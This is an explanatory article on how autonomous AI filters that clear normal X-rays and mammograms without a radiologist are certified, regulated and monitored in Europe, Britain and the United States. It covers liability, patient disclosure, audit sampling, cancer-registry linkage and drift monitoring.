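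Oxipit announced ChestLink's certification in 2022. By then the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, where people still checked the reports, and Oxipit says these sites found no clinically relevant errors. The company limits ChestLink to normal X-rays because radiologists often disagree about abnormal ones and use the patient's history, which the AI doesn't have. Each new customer starts by testing ChestLink on old X-rays to see how much of the work it could take over. ChestLink then drafts reports for staff to check before it issues any by itself.

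The certificate cleared ChestLink for use in 32 European countries, and Oxipit expected it to first run fully autonomously in early 2023. One customer is a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. It uses ChestLink in check-ups for employees and drivers so that healthy people can go home quickly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. This setting suits a filter because most of the people examined are healthy. The imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

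Vara announced its certificate on September 2, 2026. The certificate allows the AI to report an examination as normal without a radiologist reading it, but only in organized breast screening, not for women with symptoms or for diagnostic mammograms. At least one radiologist must read every other examination.

Vara cites PRAIM as an important part of the evidence, but PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, and its rule-out results were only calculated. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive.

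The certificate also allows a larger cut in human reading than that calculation covered. Leaving the tagged examinations unread and keeping two readers for each of the others would remove 57% of readings. Also cutting the others to one reader each would remove about 78%, but there would be no second radiologist to catch what the first might miss.

Vara describes its products as certified for both 2D and 3D mammograms but doesn't specify whether that applies to autonomous triage. If it does, a program that uses 3D should ask for separate evidence for 3D, because the AI in the Córdoba trial cleared more cancers on 3D images than on 2D ones.

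### Guidelines and radiation law

A CE mark lets a company sell a product, but screening programs do not have to use it. National guidelines set the number of readers, and Vara acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet permit autonomous triage. Its chief executive, Jonas Muff, does not expect programs to adopt it immediately. He argues that guideline writers had nothing to consider until a certified product existed, and that the certificate will make it easier to study the filter in real screening.

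European specialists were more cautious a year earlier. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, give the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations. They accept that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but treat every commercial tool as an optional aid that the radiologist may overrule. Rule-out doesn't fit that recommendation, because a radiologist can't overrule the AI on a case they never see.

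X-rays, mammograms and CT scans also come under radiation-protection law. *Chapter VII Medical Exposures* of the EU's 2013 directive requires every medical exposure to radiation to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which is defined to include "clinical evaluation of the outcome" (EUR-Lex, 2014). It is unclear whether this means a person has to look at each image. A country might let a practitioner take responsibility for a filter that he or she has set up and supervises, or it might require a human to read every image.

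Great Britain is stricter. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* allows software to support the evaluation of an image but rules out autonomous use. The NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* adds that only trained human operators can be responsible for the evaluation. The operator need not be a radiologist. The government's guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle what the regulations mean. For now, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced".

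Peter Corscadden, Oxipit's chief executive, thinks the barrier may be "a misunderstanding, or a mirage". He suggests in Oxipit (2025), written after a panel at a British imaging conference, that the concerns fade if a radiologist can sign the AI's report and the hospital has strong quality checks. But this saves little work if the radiologist opens the image and reads the case before signing. If they sign without opening it, they have not evaluated the case, and it is hard to see how the signature would satisfy the guidance.

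Corscadden also points out that a third of UK departments already issue automatic reports for some images or leave them unreported. This is a good argument for using AI on images that no radiologist would otherwise read, but a weaker one for taking away images that radiologists do read.

MRI and ultrasound use no ionizing radiation, so these rules would not block an AI filter for those scans. In research that Schiaffino and colleagues describe, an AI dismissed 40% of negative breast MRI scans with 100% sensitivity, and a follow-up study found a figure of 33%. Such a filter would still need its own certificate and inclusion in national guidelines.

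### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, including by disregarding or overriding an output or stopping the system. The article does not require a person to check every output, so it does not forbid rule-out.

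This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Muff's statement that the Act requires human oversight of such products is therefore premature. Vara presents its monitoring system, which can return a site to full human reading, as meeting the future requirement. Whether it does will depend largely on what the people running the system can see and do, because software supervising other software is not human oversight by itself.

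Some filters may never have to meet the requirement. A product already on the market before August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. This exemption also covers new copies of the same model. It favors manufacturers that avoid changing their software, although an AI filter may need updates as X-ray machines and patients change. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, which may apply to filters in public screening programs.

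The rules could change again before then. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

### Four classes of software in the United States

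The FDA has separate classes for radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages. The table shows the four main ones, and none of them covers a filter.

| Class | What the software does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (§ 892.2070) | Marks parts of an image | The radiologist's full review |
| Diagnosis (§ 892.2060) | Rates a suspicious area that the user has picked out | The diagnosis |
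| Detection and diagnosis (§ 892.2090) | Finds suspicious areas and rates them | A complete review and the diagnosis |
| Triage and notification (§ 892.2080) | Flags cases that may be urgent | Every case in the queue |

Detection software may not be used for triage, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. A company that wants its detection software to reorder a list therefore needs a separate clearance.

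Companies usually bring products in these classes to market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. In October 2025, a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai asked the agency to drop this requirement under certain conditions. The FDA notice inviting comments covered all four classes. The agency received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and denied the petition on April 1, 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA's reasons included the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale.

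The petition would have let manufacturers judge for themselves how risky a device was and what monitoring it needed. The FDA replied that a clearance for one product does not prove that a company can develop the next one properly. Over several years, it had put every submission in one product category on hold, each partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the companies that made them had already obtained authorization for a similar device.

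The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software unsafe, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA disagreed because a radiologist may not learn the correct diagnosis until after a misdiagnosis, and often can't tell a correct alarm on a mammogram from a false one without a biopsy. This objection is stronger for a filter, since no radiologist looks at the images it clears and nobody orders a biopsy.

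Granting the petition would not have legalized rule-out, because the limits in the table would have remained. The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, which describe future updates and are reviewed by the FDA together with the original product. A plan could cover retraining a triage tool on images from a new scanner, but not turning that tool into a filter, because that would be a new intended use.

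If Vara is right that its breast AI was the first anywhere to get permission for this use, the FDA had authorized no mammogram filter before September 2026. No FDA authorization of a filter for other X-rays or scans has come to light, though it is less certain that none exists. Federal quality standards also require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms and the report to name that physician. A company could therefore win authorization for a mammogram filter that American clinics can't use until those standards change.

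### Cervical smears, eyes and skin

Regulators have allowed machines to clear patients in other fields, where the images are photographs or microscope slides and radiation law does not apply.

In 1998, the FDA approved AutoPap for the first reading of cervical smears. AutoPap ranked slides by how likely they were to be abnormal, and a laboratory could archive up to 25% of them without human review. People also had to give a second reading to at least 15% of slides, which the machine chose from those it ranked as most suspicious. American laboratories already had to recheck about 10% of negative slides, so people made roughly 90 readings per 100 slides instead of 110, a reduction of less than a fifth. The approval excluded women at high risk. It also helped that cervical cancer usually develops slowly and that women come back for repeat tests, so a later test might still find a missed abnormality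 in time.

IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, followed in April 2018. No similar device existed, so the FDA used its De Novo route, which authorizes a new type of device and creates a class for later products. In primary care clinics, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months, and no clinician interprets the photographs. In a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%.

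A sensitivity of 87% would be far too low for a chest X-ray filter, but the FDA noted that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. If the disease is equally common in those who go and those who don't, even perfect eye doctors would find only about 50 of 100 cases in a given year. A test given to every patient at an ordinary clinic visit could find 87. A mammogram filter, by contrast, removes readings that women already get.

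In 2025, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) conditionally recommended DERM, an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions in patients urgently referred for suspected cancer. Most of these patients turn out not to have skin cancer, and DERM can identify patients who don't need an urgent appointment with a dermatologist. NHS services may use it for three years while they collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin. The time limit lets NICE withdraw its support if the results are poor.

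In each case, the regulator or adviser limited what the machine could do or what would count as enough evidence to continue. The AutoPap approval is the closest precedent for a radiology filter, because the machine replaced human readings. A screening program could copy its design by capping the share of mammograms that AI may clear and using some of the time saved for extra readings of suspicious ones.

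### Who is liable for a missed case

When a radiologist overlooks a tumor, a court can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. But if an AI filter misses the tumor and clears the patient, no radiologist has judged the image. The decisions that led to the miss came earlier, when the manufacturer designed the AI and the hospital chose the cut-off, the safeguards and which patients the AI would screen.

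There is little case law on who should pay. The Royal College of Radiologists describes proposals to share liability between the manufacturer and either the hospital or the government, and to make the manufacturer solely liable when AI works autonomously. Some of its members believe that a clinician will always bear some of the responsibility, however much the AI does. The College wants a national discussion that includes patients and companies and also covers whether a doctor might be negligent for not using AI.

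Making the manufacturer solely liable would give it a strong reason to avoid misses and would protect radiologists from blame for cases they never saw. But it would give hospitals less reason to avoid choosing a risky cut-off or using the filter on the wrong patients. Shared liability fits better because the hospital makes many of these choices, although an injured patient might have to wait while the hospital and manufacturer argue over the cause.

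The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. A patient can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but still has to establish that the product was defective. One missed cancer may not be enough, because a filter with a sensitivity of 97% will miss three cancers in 100 even when it works as promised.

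### Whether patients must be told

Patients may have no way of knowing that only a machine has examined their images. Oxipit offers to add a disclaimer to ChestLink's reports, worded to suit the institution's preferences and local rules. Two patients with the same result could therefore get different information from different hospitals.

European law does not clearly settle whether women must be told that AI alone read their screening images. The AI Act explicitly requires telling people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses, which does not generally include AI for reading medical images. Data protection law may go further. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and it requires organizations to tell them about such decisions.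 A normal result that ends a woman's screening until her next invitation could well count as having a significant effect, but this is open to interpretation.

There are good reasons to tell patients that no radiologist read their images, even where the law does not require it. In polling for the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology as long as clinicians had enough oversight, but clinicians have no oversight of the individual cases a rule-out system clears. A doctor who knows that no radiologist has seen an X-ray can also ask a radiologist to read it if the patient's symptoms don't fit a normal result. This only works if the notice is on the report, because a doctor could not tell from a general leaflet about AI which images nobody had read.

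## Checking a filter in use

Once nobody reads the cases that a filter removes, the filter's mistakes no longer appear in the hospital's records. Screening then finds cancers only in the cases that the filter sent for human review, so measuring the filter's sensitivity against those cancers always gives 100%.

Suppose the breast filter from the earlier table, which normally misses 3% of cancers, starts missing 30% after the hospital changes its X-ray machines. Of the 60 cancers per 10,000 women, it now passes on 42 instead of 58. A radiologist who finds 84% of those passed on then finds 35 instead of 49. A service that screens 10,000 women a year might attribute the drop to chance, because when 49 cancers are expected, the number found can randomly vary from about 35 to 63.

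### Silent running before launch

A silent run, in which radiologists read every case and nobody acts on the AI's results, shows whether the cut-off suits the hospital's own machines and patients.

Setting the cut-off can take several attempts. In London, Kelly and colleagues reset theirs after two weeks, aiming for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader, who recalled 4.7% at both services after the reset. The AI met the target at one service, where it recalled 6.7%, but missed it at the other, where it still recalled 10%.

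Silent running can also reveal faults outside the AI. De Vries and colleagues report that in the Scottish GEMINI study, an old coding error caused sessions to time out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached the AI. Radiologists read these women's mammograms anyway. In a service with a filter, any case without a score must go to a radiologist automatically. If the software treated a missing score as a low one, it would clear women whose images neither the AI nor a human had examined.

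A silent run is usually too short to measure how many cancers the filter misses. If a filter makes no mistakes in n cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The London run included 73 screen-detected cancers. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month silent run in South Birmingham that included 78. Even if a filter passed all 78 to human readers, its true miss rate could be almost 4%. The Birmingham team also reviewed only cases that the AI or the human readers had wanted to recall, so it would not have found a cancer that both had missed.

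### Re-reading a sample of removed cases

After launch, the most direct check is to have radiologists read a random sample of the cases the filter has removed. The 3/n rule gives the sample size. If the true rate of missed cancers is r, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The breast filter clears 1.8 cancers among 6,463 removed mammograms, or about 2.8 per 10,000. To show that the rate is no higher than this, a service needs to re-read about 10,800 removed cases and find no missed cancers.

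A filter that works as designed would nearly always fail this test, because 10,800 of its removed mammograms contain three cancers on average. The service therefore has to decide in advance how many misses are too many. It needs to re-read about 32,000 removed mammograms to have an 80% chance of noticing that the rate of misses has doubled, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

These numbers hold only if the re-readers find every cancer. In the study by Taib and colleagues, radiologists without AI found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed. At that rate, the sample would need about 15,200 re-readings instead of 10,800. When the radiologists could see the AI's result, they found only 39%, which would raise the number to about 27,600. A service should therefore mix the sample into the ordinary list and hide the AI's scores.

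Without an audit, the filter reduces the number of cases to read by 65%. The table shows how much of this reduction remains if one radiologist does all the re-readings within a year.

| Women screened per year | Cases removed | Saving after 10,800 re-readings | Saving after 15,200 re-readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,463 | Not enough cases | Not enough cases |
| 50,000 | 32,314 | 43% | 34% |
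| 100,000 | 64,628 | 54% | 49% |
| 300,000 | 193,890 | 61% | 60% |

A small service would take 20 months to collect 10,800 removed cases, even if it re-read every one and so saved no work. Small services would have to pool their audits, although a pooled result could hide a problem at one service.

Re-reading 10,800 mammograms would take 117 hours at 39 seconds each, the German average for mammograms tagged as normal. If radiologists recalled 1.1% of the women, as they did in Germany when not using the AI viewer, about 120 would have further tests and two or three of them would be found to have cancer.

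The rate may also be higher than 2.8 per 10,000. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, radiologists found 6 cancers per 10,000 mammograms (95% confidence interval 3 to 12) among women without previous breast surgery or biopsy clips whose mammograms the AI had rated low-risk. The chest X-ray filter is much easier to audit because about five of the 1,420 X-rays it would remove are urgent. About 850 re-readings that find no urgent cases are enough to bound that rate.

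A service can learn more from the same number of re-readings by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where missed cancers are more likely, and weighting the results to correct for this. It still has to sample the lowest scores, because even obvious cancers can score far lower on a new machine. In the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, the median score for cancers found by screening was 75 on Siemens machines and 28 on Philips machines.

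### Cancer registries and later scans

A service can link its records to a cancer registry to find women who received a normal result from the filter and were later diagnosed with cancer. This is the only one of these checks that can find cancers that both the AI and a re-reader would miss. It also requires little reading. England has about 30 interval cancers per 10,000 women screened, so reviewers would look at no more than 30 earlier mammograms instead of thousands.

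A rise in the overall interval cancer rate would be too small for one service to detect, so reviewers have to judge whether each cancer was visible on the earlier mammogram.

Linkage also has to include the next screening round, because many missed cancers cause no symptoms before then. But if the same filter clears the woman again, that round won't reveal the cancer either.

Local records may be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that some screening services' databases lacked interval cancers, and they had to add cases to match the national figures. Results also take years. The Swedish MASAI trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, according to ecancer, and its full results on interval cancers came out in 2026. By the time a service has comparable figures for its own filter, it may be using different software and X-ray machines.

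A hospital can check a chest X-ray filter by looking at CT scans that patients had in the weeks after the filter cleared their X-rays. This is quicker, but it mostly covers patients whose doctors were still worried, so it can't give the miss rate for all patients.

### Known cancers as test cases

A hospital can also test the filter on old images known to be abnormal and count how many the filter clears. Human readers in the UK already take tests like this in a quality assurance scheme called PERFORMS. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 mammograms to compare a commercial AI with 1,258 human readers from the scheme.

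This test requires no human reading, so a hospital can repeat it after every software update and see which cancers the new version no longer flags. In a set of 200 known cancers, a filter that misses 3% would clear about six, and one that misses 10% would clear about 20.

The filter can pass this test for the wrong reason. When the AI studied by Kelly and colleagues flagged a mammogram from a woman who later had an interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact lesion only 58% of the time. The hospital should therefore record what the AI marked as well as whether it flagged the case.

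Old images can't show how the filter handles images from a new machine. De Vries and colleagues suggest using realistic breast phantoms, objects that imitate breast tissue, to check performance after changes to the imaging system. A phantom can reveal a change in scores, but it can't represent every way a cancer can look. Test sets of past cancers also mostly leave out cancers that nobody found.

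### A second AI as a safety net

A second AI can examine every case that the first reader calls normal and send the suspicious ones to a radiologist. Tourasse and colleagues (2026) tested this with a human first reader in *AI as a Safety-Net Reader for Mammograms*. In France, a second radiologist checks the mammograms that the first considers normal or benign. According to the registry entry on MedPath, the study used 55,589 of these mammograms from six radiology centers, taken between 2015 and 2019 so that two years of follow-up were available.

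In *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, Murphy reports 183 additional recalls, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses. Murphy attributes these recalls to the AI, but they more likely came from the second radiologists, because the AI had rated one of the 12 cancers low-risk. The other 11 were among the 23% of mammograms, about 13,000, that the AI did not rate low-risk. A radiologist who checked only those would have found one of these cancers per 1,200 mammograms. With only 12 cancers to go on, the true share that the AI would catch could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

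This result doesn't carry over to a filter, because a filter's first reader is an AI. In Moscow, other AI products caught only 74 of the 290 significant abnormalities that the first products had missed on chest X-rays. Two products may have learned from similar images and so have the same weaknesses. A second AI is still worth considering because it can check every removed case instead of a sample, but agreement between the two products doesn't prove that a case was cleared correctly.

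Reviewing the flagged cases can be quick. In GEMINI, where the AI checked cases after two human readers, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. More than half of the cases that radiologists decided not to recall showed no notable change since the previous mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared finished reports with the images and flagged 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed these in under five hours, about three seconds each, and found 47 with relevant missed findings. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47. The radiologist who did the first review worked for the software's manufacturer. A hospital should avoid this when auditing a filter.

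### What to watch every day

None of these checks quickly reveals drift, a change in how the AI behaves. A service can watch for drift by monitoring the share of cases removed and the distribution of scores, which can both be measured without a diagnosis.

Staff can detect a change of machine within a day by counting low scores. In the Swiss study, 76.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and 95% of those from Philips machines scored below the general cut-off. At a site that took 100 mammograms a day on a Siemens machine, staff would expect 68 to 85 scores below the cut-off. If the site switched to a Philips machine and got 95, they could stop the filter that evening.

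The service has to track scores separately for each machine. If a quarter of its mammograms came from the Philips machine, the overall share of low scores would rise by less than five percentage points, which staff might overlook. The service should also record each machine's model and software version. On Hologic machines, the AI in Kelly and colleagues' study recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% on an older one. For a filter, a shift toward lower scores would be more dangerous than a shift toward higher ones.

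Scores can also change because the mix of patients has changed. In the American study of women with previous breast surgery, the AI rated 52% of their mammograms as low-risk, compared with 64% in the reference group. If a clinic begins screening a higher proportion of these women, the filter will remove a smaller share of cases even though the AI hasn't changed.

The cancer detection rate is a more direct measure than the scores but takes much longer to show a change. If screening normally finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a service must screen about 23,000 women for an 80% chance of noticing that the rate has fallen by a fifth. At 1,000 women a week, that takes more than five months. Checking groups of women separately takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group.

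### New baselines for readers

Services also monitor each radiologist's recall and detection rates, but limits set for unfiltered lists no longer apply once a filter is in use. Suppose a radiologist recalls 4% of women on a full list. If the filter removes 65% of cases but none of the women this radiologist would recall, the recall rate on the remaining list is about 11%. The radiologist may then appear to recall too many women, despite making the same decisions.

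The detection rate can also hide a drop in performance. On the remaining list, the same radiologist should find about 14 cancers per 1,000. A radiologist who finds 10 seems to have doubled the old rate but is finding about a quarter fewer cancers than expected.

A service can calculate new baselines from the silent run, using only the cases that the AI would have passed on. These will need adjusting after launch, since readers may shift their criterion when abnormal cases become more common. If the service instead treats the first months after launch as normal, it could build an early problem into the baseline. A radiologist who reads 2,000 remaining cases a year should find about 27 cancers, but chance alone could make that 17 or 37, so one year's count is weak evidence of a reader's performance.

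### ATMON and the return to full reading

Vara's certified mammogram filter comes with a monitoring system called Autonomous-Triage Monitoring (ATMON). Vara says ATMON tracks each site's cut-off (its operating point), changes in X-ray machines, system health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these signals move outside defined limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading. Vara offers ATMON to all its customers, including those who don't use the filter. Other companies sell monitoring too. Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026) describes a product that tracks how Lunit's breast AI performs at each site.

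ATMON tracks the right signals for catching drift quickly. Vara says it is based on seven years of monitoring the AI on every case in clinical use, but radiologists were also reading those cases, so many of the AI's misses were visible. Vara's announcement does not mention re-reading a sample of removed cases. Without that or a link to a cancer registry, ATMON could not detect a steady rate of missed cancers that leaves the daily signals unchanged. A company that monitors its own product also has a conflict of interest, and Kelly and colleagues call for independent monitoring platforms.

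The announcement doesn't give the limits either, which are hard to choose. If a system monitors five unrelated signals and each has a 1% chance of crossing its limit on an ordinary day, the site will return to full reading about once every 20 working days when nothing is wrong. Wider limits would cause fewer interruptions but let real drift continue longer.

A department that has cut its staff might be unable to return to double reading. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week and a radiologist takes an average of one minute to read each mammogram. Double reading takes 33 hours a week. With a filter and one radiologist for each remaining case, which Vara's certificate allows, reading takes about 10 hours, using the timings from the earlier worked example. If the service has kept only enough staff for those 10 hours, it can double-read mammograms for about 300 women a week. After four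 weeks, about 2,800 women would be waiting for results.

Returning to full reading also does not help women whom the filter has already cleared. If the drift went unnoticed for four weeks, the service would have about 2,600 more mammograms to read.

Vara compares its filter to an autopilot that hands control back to experienced pilots. An airliner's pilots are already on board, but a screening service that went back to full reading would have to find extra radiologists in a country that may not have enough. The radiologists who remain would also be out of practice with full lists. A service would face less pressure to ignore an alarm if neighboring services had agreed to share reading, or if it could return only the affected machine to full reading. But a faulty software update could affect the neighbors at the same time.

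A service could prepare to work without the filter by reading every case on randomly chosen days, with the AI's scores hidden. If it screened 100,000 women a year and did this on one day in six, it would read about 10,800 cases that the filter would otherwise have removed. The reduction in cases read would fall from 65% to 54%. A separate audit of that size would have the same effect on workload, but reading every case on some days would also keep radiologists in practice with full lists. Managers would also find out whether they have enough staff for full reading before an alarm makes it necessary.
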